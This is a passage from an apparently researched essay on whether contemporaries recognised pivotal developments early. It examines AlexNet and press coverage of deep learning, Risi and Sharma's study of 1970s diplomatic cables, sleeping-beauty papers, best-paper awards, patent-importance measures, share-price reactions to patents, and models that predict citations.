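Replacing each error with its logarithm or reciprocal gives the other two answers. AI Impacts prefers these measures because cutting an error from 2% to 1% is probably harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%.

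The test is weak because its "previous rate" depends on a single difference of 2.4 points between the only two earlier contests. If the 2011 winner had scored one point worse, the reciprocal measure would give almost 12 years, a large jump by AI Impacts' own standard, while a score one point better would give about three. AI Impacts says that two years of data leave the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". Nobody can therefore tell from these scores whether AlexNet was an ordinary advance or an extraordinary one, and nobody could have in 2012. AlexNet mattered mostly because the same method also worked for speech, translation and games, which nobody could have learned from the scores.

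### The front page of 24 November

On 24 November 2012 *The New York Times* put deep learning on its front page, under the headline "Learning Curve: No Longer Just a Human Trait". The paper had reported the transistor on page 46. Markoff (2012), in *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, as the article was called online, described "startling gains" in computer vision, speech recognition and the search for new drugs. It gave four main examples:

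- In October, Hinton's students had won a contest run by the drug company Merck to predict which molecules might make effective drugs. They entered at the last minute and knew nothing specific about how the molecules worked.
- In 2011 a Swiss program had correctly identified 99.46% of the images in a set of German traffic signs. The best of 32 people scored 99.22%.
- That summer, a system built at Google had sorted 14 million pictures into 20,000 categories. It was right only 15.8% of the time, but that was 70% better than the previous best.
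- In Tianjin, China, Microsoft's research chief, Richard Rashid, had given a talk in English while a computer translated it and spoke the Chinese in an imitation of his voice.

The article never mentions the ImageNet contest, although it was published about six weeks after the workshop and includes a photograph of Hinton's student team. The third example seems to use ImageNet pictures, since Deng and colleagues counted 14,192,122 pictures in 21,841 categories in the full collection. So Markoff reported a result on the ImageNet collection and a victory by Hinton's students, but not the contest result that later made both the collection and the students famous. He may not have heard of it, or may have thought that new drugs would interest readers more than labels for photographs.

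Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describes AlexNet's success and mentions the front-page article a few lines later, so readers could easily mistake the article for a report of the contest. According to Quartz, people at Google named the network "AlexNet" only after Google bought the team's company. Before that, a Google intern named Wojciech Zaremba had rebuilt the network from the published paper, and Google had called its copy WojNet.

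Markoff therefore recognized the trend but not the event that now represents it. This should count as a success, and a more useful one than picking out the right contest. Readers who trusted the article would have learned that an old method had suddenly improved at several unrelated tasks, which is stronger evidence of a general advance than any single score. The article also seems to have left out the crucial event partly because historians happened to date the breakthrough from a different one. The traffic-sign program came from the Swiss laboratory that had won the 2011 contests, and if historians had chosen those wins instead, the article would seem to have identified the breakthrough.

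Parts of the article were less reliable. The head of Kaggle, which organized the Merck contest, called it "the first time that deep learning won", although deep learning had already won the traffic-sign contest mentioned in the same article. The newspaper later corrected a statement that the Merck contestants had analysed 15 molecules; they had analysed thousands, in 15 files.

Hinton made the most farsighted prediction in Markoff's article. "Basically you just need to keep making it bigger and faster," he said, and it would get better. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the Toronto paper, said much the same about its own results. Companies did this over the following decade, and the networks improved. But Hinton had been promoting neural networks since the 1970s, with disappointing results for most of that time, so a reader in 2012 could not easily tell that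 he was now right. Markoff reminded readers that excitement about AI had collapsed before, notably in the 1980s.

### Marcus's reply

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, answered the article in *The New Yorker* within days. He accepted that deep learning was useful but thought it only part of what intelligent machines would need. Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018) has his own description of his position since 2012, which was to give deep learning "some (but not infinite) credit". In Marcus he repeated four specific claims from the 2012 reply and judged that they still held:

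1. Deep learning had no way to represent causes, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms.
2. It would probably struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling" or "identical to".
3. It had no obvious way to reason logically.
4. It was a long way from knowing what objects are for.

Marcus had good evidence for this in January 2018. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested 16 programs that answered questions about short passages. When they added one irrelevant sentence to each passage, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. A game-playing network that seemed to have mastered Breakout, in which the player knocks down a wall with a ball, failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. Marcus also invented the word "schmister", meaning a sister aged between 10 and 21. A person can use the word after one definition, but the deep learning systems of the time had no way to learn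 an idea from a definition.

The second, third and fourth claims are now out of date. An ordinary chatbot can use "schmister" correctly once someone defines the word, and it can explain what a ladle is for. Neural networks now write mathematical proofs that other programs check line by line. The claim about causes is harder to judge, because chatbots discuss diseases and symptoms fluently, but people disagree about whether predicting causes well amounts to representing them. The broader claim, that deep learning would need help from other methods, is also hard to judge, because today's networks often use ordinary software such as calculators and search engines.

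Marcus has not conceded. A decade after the first reply, he wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus, that the technique was best where "rough-ready results" were enough. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he maintained that the problems remained. The computer-checked proofs count heavily against his claim about rough results, since a proof with one rough step fails.

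Like Clifford Stoll writing about the internet in 1995, Marcus in 2012 described the existing technology accurately but treated its limits as more lasting than they were. He and Hinton disagreed about whether larger networks would overcome those limits or only get better at recognizing patterns. The results available then, mostly on images and speech, could not settle the question, so his doubts were reasonable. They became less reasonable as larger networks solved the problems he had named.

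Researchers in the field could be just as doubtful. In October 2012, the month of the Florence workshop, Andrej Karpathy, then a Stanford graduate student who would help found OpenAI three years later, published a blog post about computer vision and AI with the words "we are really, really far away" in its title. He discussed a photograph of President Obama playfully pressing his foot on a scale while a colleague weighed himself, and asked readers to think of everything a computer would have to know to understand it. *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) looks back on the post.

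### What companies and investors did

Technology companies moved faster than most vision researchers. Krizhevsky told Quartz that offers to buy the team's work arrived "very quickly" after the contest and that the following weeks felt "kind of surreal". He, Sutskever and Hinton set up a company with no product so that a larger one could buy it and hire them. Google did so within months, for $44 million.

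Google could easily afford that, so the purchase may have been a hedge. But other companies soon made similar commitments. In December 2013 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, attended NIPS, where his company announced that LeCun would run its new AI laboratory. *Mark Zuckerberg NIPS* (Braun, 2013), a post on a machine learning researcher's blog, called the visit "pretty remarkable" and mentioned growing hype around deep learning. The visit came little more than a year after the workshop, at about the time Girshick's team was showing vision researchers that the networks could find objects.

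Stock market investors largely missed the same development. Nvidia, which made the graphics cards in Krizhevsky's bedroom, had announced software in 2006 that let people use its cards for general calculation. By the end of 2008 its share price had fallen by 70%, and downloads of the software declined for three years after 2009. Nvidia did not foresee the development either. In 2009 Hinton told about 1,000 researchers to buy Nvidia's cards. He then asked the company for a free one, and it refused.

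Nvidia's market value was less than $10 billion in 2012. By 2024 it had grown more than 300-fold, to over $3 trillion, mainly because of demand for chips to train neural networks. Anyone who had understood what the front-page article implied for Nvidia could have made a fortune, and the article did mention the importance of graphics processors. But investors would also have had to guess that Nvidia would stay ahead of other chip makers and that companies would spend enormous sums on training. Much of that was undecided in 2012, so the low price is weaker evidence that investors made a mistake than the later rise suggests.

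### The six questions

1. **Who noticed?** LeCun and Hinton's group did at once, and so did several technology companies. Most vision researchers were impressed in October 2012 and had changed their methods within about two years. *The New York Times* noticed within weeks.
2. **How large did they think it was?** LeCun spoke of a turning point in vision, and Rashid called the gain in speech recognition the most dramatic since 1979. Few people connected either with machines of general intelligence. A history column in Communications of the ACM notes that until recently people usually called the revival of neural networks "machine learning" and not "AI".
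3. **What use did they expect?** The front-page article named conversation with machines, driverless cars, factory robots, drug discovery, marketing and policing, which is a good list. It did not suggest that the same kind of program would write essays or software.
4. **How soon?** Hardly anyone gave dates. Hinton said only that there was "no looking back now", while Karpathy thought that real understanding of pictures was far off.
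5. **What harm did they fear?** The article warned that robots might replace workers and that better facial recognition would make surveillance cheaper and more common. It said nothing about faked pictures or about losing control of the systems.
6. **What did they do about it?** Companies bought start-ups and hired professors, and researchers retrained themselves. The article mentions no proposal for regulation, and its only caution was against expecting too much.

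## Diplomats' judgments compared with historians' selections

The transistor, the internet, gene splicing and deep learning all turned out to matter, so they provide little evidence about how often people wrongly judged something important. To count those errors too, Risi and Sharma studied cables, the telegrams that American diplomats used for most of their important messages.

Risi and Sharma drew on 1,952,029 State Department cables from 1973, when the department began storing them electronically, to 1979, the last year it had released when the study began. Most were about routine business, such as officials' travel plans and embassy parties. Decades later, the department's historians chose 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official published record of American foreign policy. Risi and Sharma count those 1,723 as historic and the rest as not. They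 also treat each cable as a stand-in for an event, which is a rough measure because a long negotiation could produce many cables.

### Scoring importance from labels

The diplomats had labelled their cables for handling and filing, but nobody had asked them which ones future historians would value. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables and picked out 22 labels that seemed to show how important the sender thought the message was. They gave each label a weight, and the sum of a cable's weights is its score for importance at the time. "Cherokee", which meant that the president or the secretary of state should see the cable, raised the score, as did "eyes only" and a classification of "secret". Labels for administrative or routine business lowered it.

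The diplomats look perceptive at the very top of the scale. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution, the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia and the second treaty to limit Soviet and American nuclear weapons.

To test the rest of the scale, Risi and Sharma set a cutoff and assumed that the diplomats had called every cable above it historic. A high cutoff produces few false alarms but many misses, and a low one does the opposite. They chose the cutoff with the best F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the flagged cables the historians chose) with recall (how many of the historians' choices the labels flagged):

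F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Someone who called every cable historic would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 0.09%. The ordinary average of the two is about 50%, which is far too generous, while the F1 is 0.002.

### Adding the routine cables

Risi and Sharma started with an artificially easy test, mixing the 1,723 historic cables with an equal number of others chosen at random. They then added more of the other cables until the test included the whole archive.

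| Other cables for each historic one | F1 from the diplomats' labels | F1 from calling every cable historic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 1,132 (the whole archive) | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The labels did badly on the whole archive, but more than 20 times better than calling every cable historic. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) reported that the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to enter the official record than the lowest-scoring ones. The average cable had less than a 0.1% chance of entering the record, so one with a 4% chance was about 45 times as likely as average to be included.

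### The 1979 cables

Risi and Sharma give a full count of hits and errors only for 1979. Diplomats sent 321,654 of the cables that year, and historians later chose 168 of them. The table also shows the results of a machine-learning model they built to approximate Danto's ideal chronicler, an imagined observer who knows everything except the future.

| | Diplomats' labels | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 17 | 27 |
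| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Misses | 151 | 141 |
| Correctly passed over | 320,733 | 321,313 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10.1% | 16.1% |

The labels flagged 17 + 753 = 770 cables, so their precision was 17 / 770, or 2.2%. The historians chose 17 + 151 = 168, so recall was 17 / 168, or 10.1%. Together these give an F1 of 0.036. The earlier table's 0.05 is higher because it covers all seven years. The same calculation for the model gives 0.147, which Risi and Sharma report as 0.14. The model's F1 was therefore about four times the labels' F1 on the same cables. *Scientific American* compared the model's 0.14 with the labels' 0.05, which mixes 1979 with the full period and makes the gap look smaller.

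### Why rarity destroys precision

Precision was only 2% because there were so many ordinary cables. Matthew Connelly, the historian on the team, told *Scientific American* that the false alarms reflect "a kind of narcissism of the present", but the labels wrongly flagged only 753 of 321,486 ordinary cables, or one in 427. The next table assumes the diplomats were as discerning as they were in 1979 and changes only the number of ordinary cables mixed in with the 168 historic ones.

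| Ordinary cables for each historic one | Hits | Expected false alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.4 | 98% |
| 50 | 17 | 20 | 46% |
| 100 | 17 | 39 | 30% |
| 1,914 (as in 1979) | 17 | 753 | 2.2% |

The same judgment can have a precision of 98% or 2%, depending on how many routine cables surround the important ones. For half of the cables they flagged in 1979 to be historic, the diplomats could have raised only 17 false alarms, or about one for every 19,000 ordinary cables, and few people are that careful.

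The rarity of historic cables also lowers recall, though less directly. When half the cables are historic, a low cutoff includes most of them and few others. In the whole archive, the same cutoff would include thousands of ordinary cables, so the best F1 comes from a high cutoff that misses most of the historic ones. The 10% recall therefore partly reflects the researchers' choice of cutoff, and a lower cutoff would have raised it.

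F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but recall matters more to an archivist deciding which records to keep, who would much rather store a thousand dull cables than lose an important one. According to *Scientific American*, when the researchers tuned their model for that purpose, it discarded 96% of the cables and kept 80% of the historic ones. In a year like 1979, that would cut the number of cables to read by a factor of 25, to about 13,000. About 134 of those would be historic, a precision of only 1%.

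### What the model had to go on

The model was a set of boosted decision trees. Each tree sorts cables by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. Risi and Sharma trained the model on cables from 1973 to 1978, with the ones historians had chosen marked, and tested it on cables from 1979. The model used thousands of features, including the labels, the sender and recipient, and the mixture of 500 topics in the text. A topic is a list of words that tend to appear together, such as "Iraq", "Baghdad" and "Saddam".

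The model had an unfair advantage over anyone alive in 1979 because it was trained on selections that historians made decades later. Those selections gave it some information about historians' tastes, but none about what happened after each cable. It still fell far short of an ideal chronicler, because it used only the contents of the cables and counted words without following an argument. Adding more features brought sharply diminishing returns, but a program that could understand the text might do better, so 0.14 is not an upper limit on what anyone could have predicted. Today's language models would be hard to test fairly because their training data includes accounts of the 1980s.

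### Two methods that found different cables

The labels found 17 of the 168 historic cables and the model found 27, but only 3 cables were in both groups. Together the two methods found 41, about a quarter of the total. Historians had chosen only 3 of the 32 cables that both methods flagged, or 9%, which is no better than the model's precision by itself.

Part of the reason is that each method has its own scale and best cutoff, so the cables above one cutoff need not include those above the other. But the two methods also relied on different evidence. Risi and Sharma read the 25 false alarms that the labels scored highest and found that nearly all were secret and many were marked for urgent or high-level attention. The top two reported on very sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. The model correctly rejected both, largely because of their subjects. It gave more weight to military strategy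 and major negotiations, and its highest-ranked hit concerned ministers' talks on independence for Namibia. It also ranked a cable titled "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03%, although the sender had marked it neither urgent nor restricted and had sent it to many offices.

Risi and Sharma describe one of the 141 historic cables that the model missed, a short message from a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. It received the second-lowest score of any historic cable. The sender had filed it as administrative and left it unclassified. The official record for those years contains no other cable like it, so the model had no similar example to learn from, and "homosexuality" was not a prominent word in any of its 500 topics.

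Historians now see the message as part of an important change. The State Department had dismissed 600 people on "morals charges" by the end of 1950, according to ADST's *The Lavender Scare* (2015). In 1973 a federal judge ruled that sexual orientation alone could not justify firing a federal employee, and two years later the Civil Service Commission agreed to consider gay applicants case by case. AFSA's *Gays in the Foreign Service* quotes the department as saying in August 1982 that homosexuality in itself was no reason to deny someone a job or a security clearance.

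An attentive official could have known about the court ruling, and the people whom the policy kept out surely thought it mattered. But the sender could hardly have guessed that historians of foreign policy would one day consider the hiring of gay staff part of their subject. The cable became historic partly because historians' interests changed, and the model could not learn of that change from older selections. Risi and Sharma picked this example because it is striking, and many of the other misses may be duller, such as a cable that historians happened to choose over a nearly identical one.

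### Secrecy is not importance

The labels are an imperfect record of what diplomats thought important. A diplomat marked a cable "Cherokee" so that the right person would read it that day, but an urgent message can become worthless within days. Secrecy is an even poorer guide, because a cable might be secret only because it named an informant or would embarrass an ally. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, quotes an estimate by Rodney McDaniel, a senior official under President Reagan, that only ten percent of classification legitimately protected secrets. If he was roughly right, officials often marked cables secret out of habit.

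The diplomats might have done better if someone had asked them, "Will historians care about this?" Risi and Sharma acknowledge that their choice of labels and weights was subjective. The two historians who set the weights also knew how the 1970s had turned out, which may have raised the labels' score slightly.

The labels may also have influenced the historians. The Office of the Historian, which compiles the official record, singled out files rich in "Nodis" cables, which nobody could distribute without permission, when it described its sources on the Iranian hostage crisis. Historians who begin with such files will tend to choose cables that diplomats had marked as sensitive, which would make the diplomats look more farsighted than they were.

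### One cable among many

Historians documenting a negotiation might print three cables out of several hundred. Flagging any of the others would count as a false alarm, even though they concern the right event. Risi and Sharma checked for this by reading all 200 cables that the model flagged. Of its 173 false alarms, 83 were about the same subjects as its hits. Counting those 83 as correct raises the model's precision from 13.5% to 55% (110 of 200). Its recall stays at 16%, because it still found only 27 of the historians' 168 choices. F1 rises to only about 0.25, or 0.24 as Risi and Sharma report it. An automatic check, which accepted cables whose text resembled that of a historic one, barely changed precision, so the correction depends on a human reader's judgment of what counts as the same subject.

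Risi and Sharma do not report the same correction for the diplomats' labels, which may need it more. If only a tenth of the labels' 753 false alarms concerned events that historians documented, precision would rise from 2% to about 12%. Judging by the ten highest-scoring cables, the true share could be much larger.

### Missing volumes

The official record was also incomplete. The law requires historians to publish each volume within 30 years of the events, but they were far behind. According to the Office of the Historian's *Status of the Foreign Relations of the United States Series* (2020), the first volume on the hostage crisis, which began in November 1979, came out in November 2020, a year after the cable study. The volume on the Iranian Revolution was still awaiting declassification. The Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation, a panel of outside scholars, mostly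 blamed the Defense Department for delays at the time. In December 2017, the department had refused outright to release 589 documents that the historians wanted to print.

A 1979 cable about the revolution could therefore count as historic only if historians had already used it in a volume on something else. Otherwise, a diplomat who marked it for the president's attention was counted as raising a false alarm, even though the revolution was one of the most important events of the decade. The totals fit this explanation. Historians had chosen about one in 1,050 cables from 1973 to 1978 but only one in 1,915 from 1979, even though 1979 was an eventful year. Risi and Sharma do not discuss the gap. The gap probably lowered the measured precision of both methods, and it affects the only year for which they published a full table.

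Even a complete record would be selective, because by law it documents major decisions and significant diplomacy by the US government. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the hostage volume says that the volume focuses mainly on policymaking in Washington. An excellent report on a change in a foreign society might be left out because no American decision depended on it, or because a White House memo made the same point.

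### How far historians agree

The study assumes that historians' choices are the right answers. An earlier experiment, described in History Lab's *Machine Made History*, suggests how much those answers depend on who is choosing. History Lab, the Columbia University group behind the cable collection, had a computer search 1.7 million cables from 1973 to 1977 for subjects on which traffic rose well above normal. It also asked Daniel Sargent, a historian who had just published a book on American foreign policy in the 1970s, to rank the period's most important events before he saw the computer's list.

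| Event | Rank by cable traffic | Sargent's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of South Vietnam, 1975 | 4 | 31 |
| Panama Canal treaties, 1977 | 6 | 8 |
| Arab-Israeli war, October 1973 | 7 | 1 |
| Coup in Chile, 1973 | 41 | 18 |
| Poor countries' demand for a new economic order, 1974 | Below 10 | 2 |
| Arrest of China's Gang of Four, 1976 | Below 10 | 7 |

The researchers removed the two largest surges, in cables about visas and transport, from the computer's list because filing habits had caused them.

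Sargent deliberately judged events by what followed. The struggle over who would succeed Mao Zedong "barely registered with Americans at the time", he wrote, but it led to China's economic reforms. Only later events could reveal that Americans had missed its importance. His low ranking of the fall of South Vietnam is more debatable. He thought the outcome was already inevitable by then, but hindsight bias makes outcomes look inevitable. He acknowledged that his list reflected his own view of the decade, in which economics, energy and human rights were displacing the Cold War. A historian of the Cold War would probably have ranked the events differently.

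Risi and Sharma do not settle how far scholars agree about which records are historic, and this greatly affects how their results should be read. If a second team of historians working independently would have chosen only half of the same cables, then even a model that predicted the first team's choices perfectly would score about 0.5 against the second team's. The model's 0.14 should then be compared with 0.5 rather than 1.

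Nobody seems to have run such a test, and historians' judgment has rarely been formally tested at all. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) propose that historians predict what unopened archives contain and then check. Their example suggests this might be humbling, since at least one historian had concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States stopped being an issue in 1940, but newly found records show that they caused friction for decades. The proposal has no results so far, and it concerns predicting facts more than judging importance.

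### From diplomacy to technology

Risi and Sharma conclude that Danto was "substantively correct", because successful predictions become a shrinking share of the total as the number of events grows. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that contemporaries could tell a good deal about which cables would matter, but not enough to pick out one in 1,915 reliably. In 1979, a cable that the labels flagged was about 42 times as likely as an average one to be historic, even with the missing volumes and the duplicates counted against the diplomats.

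The 2% figure should not be applied to inventions, which are probably harder to judge. The diplomats all worked for one organization that used standard labels, and the importance of a war or treaty is often clear within months, whereas the transistor's most important use took many years to emerge. But inventions may be easier to judge in one way, because, unlike negotiations, they can be tested by other researchers, as vision researchers did with AlexNet within about a year.

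The rarity of pivotal cases makes false alarms a problem for inventions too. Suppose an expert recognized every pivotal invention and wrongly flagged only one ordinary invention in 427, matching the diplomats' error rate for ordinary cases. The expert would still raise more false alarms than hits if ordinary inventions outnumbered pivotal ones by more than 427 to one.

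## Early recognition in citations, prizes, patents and share prices

Citations, prizes and share prices record contemporaries' judgments, as did the labels diplomats put on cables in the 1970s. These records cover many unimportant items as well as important ones. Researchers usually check these judgments against later citations, which are a rough substitute for the later consensus because a much-cited paper may not have changed anything outside its field.

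### Papers that woke up late

A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that gets few citations for years and then a great many. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22.4 million papers from more than a century of natural and social science, all with at least one citation. For each paper they drew a straight line from its citations in the year it appeared to its citations in its best year. They then measured how far the paper fell below that line each year:

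*B* = sum of (*ℓ* − *c*) / max(1, *c*), over every year up to the peak,

where *c* is the paper's citations that year and *ℓ* is the height of the line. They call *B* the beauty coefficient. Suppose nobody cites a paper for ten years and then 20 people cite it in the next year, its best. The line rises by two a year, the gaps are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and *B* is 90. If the same paper had slept for twenty years, *B* would be 190. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores zero.

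The highest score, 11,600, went to Herbert Freundlich's 1906 chemistry paper on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces. Its citations rose sharply starting in 2002. The top 15 also include Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis and the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics. Citations began to rise sharply in 2002 for Pearson's paper and in 1994 for the quantum mechanics paper. Some of these papers were recognized long before they were widely cited. Niels Bohr published a reply to the 1935 paper within months, and statisticians had used Pearson's technique for decades before they started citing him for it.

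Ke and colleagues call such papers "far from exceptional", because scores vary continuously, with no gap between sleeping papers and ordinary ones. Any count therefore depends on the cutoff. The top 1%, some 220,000 papers, score 33 or more. But a paper with no citations for ten years and only eight in the next year would score 36, so many papers in that group may be fairly minor. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls delayed recognition more or less rare, and says the usual well-cited paper gets most of its credit within three to five years. Both accounts can be right, since Ke and colleagues describe the whole distribution and the 2016 paper describes the typical paper.

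These overlooked papers often gained attention because people in another field found a use for them. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, about 80% got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a small social network went almost unnoticed for about 30 years. Researchers who wrote programs to find communities in networks then adopted it as a standard test, a use its first readers could hardly have foreseen.

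The timing of recognition also differs between scientists and inventors. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated two beauty coefficients, which measure delayed recognition, for each of 852,919 papers, one from citations in other papers and one from citations in patents. The correlation between the two was only 0.09, so scientists and inventors were mostly late to different papers.

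The beauty coefficient does not help identify false alarms, because a paper that was heavily cited in its first year and then forgotten scores about zero, and so does a classic whose yearly citations peaked immediately.

### What best-paper juries picked

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where a jury often names one or more accepted papers the best before most people have read them. *Peer-Selected "Best Papers"* (Wainer, Eckmann and Rocha, 2015) compared the winners' citations with those of other papers from the same conference and year. It used Scopus data for 12 conferences, with 168 winners among 19,421 papers, and a Google Scholar sample for 17 others, with 170 winners among 1,577 papers.

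A winner had more citations than a randomly chosen rival 72% of the time in the first set and 78% of the time in the second; chance would give 50%. In the Scopus set, 51% of the winners were among the most-cited tenth of papers at their conference.

Of the 168 prizes, about 86 (51%) went to papers that reached the top tenth, roughly five times what random picks would achieve. Those 86 were only 4% of the roughly 1,940 papers in the top tenth. Even if every prize had gone to a top-tenth paper, the juries would have picked less than 9% of them.

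The prize itself might have attracted the citations. Wainer and colleagues doubt this, because the winners' advantage was about as large eight years after the conference as two years after, and they would expect the effect of publicity to fade. This argument is not very strong, since early publicity can bring citations that lead to more citations. They add that publishers' websites often did not mention which papers had won. The juries might also have favoured well-known authors. But when a winner was compared with another paper that shared an author, the winner had more citations 74% of the time, so the juries were judging more than reputation.

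Experts who choose papers after publication can see how readers reacted, but they do not seem to do much better in the studies that Wainer and colleagues review. In seven finance and economics journals, the prize-winning paper was the most cited in its volume a quarter of the time. Faculty of 1000, a service in which biologists recommend published papers, picked 103 ecology papers from 2005, and none was among the 11 most cited. In a study of nearly all the service's recommendations, about half of the recommended papers were in the most cited 10%, much like the conference winners.

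A best-paper jury chooses only among papers that reviewers have accepted. The reviewers for Hypertext '91 rejected Tim Berners-Lee's paper on the Web, so a study of best-paper awards would not count it as a miss.

### Patents that later inventors resembled

Patent citations are less useful for judging old inventions because the US Patent Office has recorded them consistently only since 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent got its first recorded citation in 1956. Some recent citations are also odd. A patent on a way of swinging on a swing, issued to a five-year-old in 2002, has 11 citations, several of them from patents on proteins that bind to DNA.

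In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2020), Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues looked for breakthroughs by comparing the wording of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. They reasoned that a breakthrough should resemble few earlier patents and many later ones.

They first gave each word in a patent a weight, which was high if the patent used the word often and earlier patents seldom did. Looking only at earlier patents matters. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". So many later patents copied the phrase that an ordinary count over all years would treat it as commonplace and make Tesla's patent look dull. Kelly and colleagues then scored the similarity of each pair of patents from 0 to 1 and calculated

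importance = (total similarity to patents of the next 10 years) / (total similarity to patents of the previous 5 years).

If a patent's scores total 20 for the earlier patents and 60 for the later ones, its importance is 3. A routine patent in a busy field might have totals of 60 and 60, so its importance would be 1.

Kelly and colleagues tested their measure on about 250 patents that online lists describe as historic. On average, the measure ranked these above 74% of all patents, while citations ranked them above 54%. Most of that gap came from comparing patents across eras. After an adjustment for year of issue, the figures were 78% and 75%. The measure put pasteurization and Morse code in the bottom fifth. Since the lists contain only famous successes, the test doesn't show how many obscure patents also score highly. Kelly and colleagues call the top 10% of patents breakthroughs, which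 would be about 900,000 patents, far more than anyone would call pivotal.

Nobody can calculate this score when a patent is issued, because the numerator requires ten years of later patents. The denominator is available at issue, but it measures only how unusual an invention is, and many unusual inventions are useless. The score therefore reflects what later inventors did rather than what contemporaries thought. A version with a shorter window gives some early warning. Kelly and colleagues compared patents that the same owner received in the same year and technical class, using windows of one, five and ten years. After the window closed, patents at the 90th percentile of importance received 20–25% more citations than those at the median.

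The ranking also depends on how one measures similarity. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) found that recent language models are much better than weighted word counts at matching people's judgments of which patents are alike.

### Share prices on patent day

The Patent Office issues patents on Tuesdays and publishes the list the same day, so investors learn of each one at a known time. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) covers 1.8 million patents that publicly traded American firms received between 1926 and 2010. For each patent, it takes the firm's share return from Tuesday to Thursday and subtracts the market's return.

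Some of investors' reactions to patents look perceptive. In November 2001 Amazon received a patent on using shopping carts to generate personal recommendations, and its shares rose 34% in two days, adding $900 million to its value. The same year IBM patented a system for reserving the toilet on an aeroplane. That patent ranked in the top fifth for its year by citations, but IBM's shares slipped slightly and the company later let the patent lapse.

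Share prices are more volatile than usual in the days after a patent is granted. From the size of the increase, Kogan and colleagues estimated that patents account for only about 1.5% of the variance in three-day returns after a grant. If two equally volatile firms each received a patent on the same day, the firm whose shares rose more would have the more valuable patent, relative to its size, only about 52% of the time under the study's assumptions.

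Kogan and colleagues calculated a patent's dollar value by estimating how much of the firm's stock return was due to the patent and multiplying that by the firm's market value. They then divided by 0.44, because about 56% of applications succeed and investors would already have priced in that chance. The median estimate was $3.2 million in 1982 dollars. If a firm received several patents on the same day, each was assigned an equal share of the value, so the method cannot distinguish a great invention from a trivial one patented by the same firm that day.

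They then compared these values with the citations each patent later received. The last column below shows their coefficients as the extra value that goes with a doubling of citations (strictly, of citations plus one).

| Patents compared within the same technology and year, allowing for | Coefficient | Extra value if citations double |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.174 | 12.8% |
| Firm size | 0.099 | 7.1% |
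| Firm size and volatility | 0.054 | 3.8% |
| Those and lasting differences between firms | 0.013 | 0.9% |
| Firm size and all differences between firms in each year | 0.004 | 0.3% |

The first row overstates how well investors judged patents, because the firm's market value is part of the formula and large firms may also produce more influential patents. The last row compares patents that the same firm received in the same year, so it is the closest test of whether investors could tell better inventions from worse ones, and it shows that they barely could. The link does seem to be real, because when Kogan and colleagues repeated the calculation 500 times with random issue dates, the results centred on zero.

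There are reasons to expect a weak link even if investors are shrewd. A firm may have announced the invention long before the patent was granted, in which case investors learn only that the firm has secured the legal right to it. Investors also care about profit, and a small technical advance that blocks competitors can be worth more than a large one that everybody copies.

Investors were better at predicting profit. Firms whose patents drew a share-price response one standard deviation stronger than average grew 2.5% to 4.6% more over the next five years. Firms that did not innovate grew 2.7% to 5.1% less when their rivals did. Citation counts predicted a firm's own growth somewhat less well and did not predict the harm to rivals.

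Share prices are less reliable when investors are excited. Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, used more than a million patents and found that during bubbles an innovation raised its owner's share price by 40% more than later results justified. Rivals' shares hardly moved, although their profits suffered. Investors seem to have understood that the technology mattered but paid as if every firm would win, as many did with internet companies in 1999. By contrast, Nicholas (2008), in *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, concluded that investors in the 1920s boom were responding to the quality of firms' inventions, and that the crash of 1929 did not much change the value they put on firms' knowledge relative to their physical assets.

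### Programs that predict impact

Several groups have recently trained programs to make these judgments at the moment of publication. For *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) collected almost three million preprints, papers that scientists post online without waiting for a journal. For each test, they trained a network only on papers from the previous several years. The network's only inputs are a paper's title, abstract and date. For papers from early 2021, its ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with the ranking by citations five years later (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation).

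That is a strong result for so little information, but some of it may have been easy to achieve. Li and Jacobson did not adjust for field, so the program gets credit for simply identifying subjects that attract more citations. It also processes abstracts with a newer language model, which may have been trained on text written after 2021. In a second test, on 62,555 papers from early 2024, the program scored 0.58 for citations over two years and the chatbot model GPT-4o scored 0.34. Li and Jacobson chose GPT-4o because its training data ended before those papers appeared, so the result is weak evidence of how today's much stronger models would perform.

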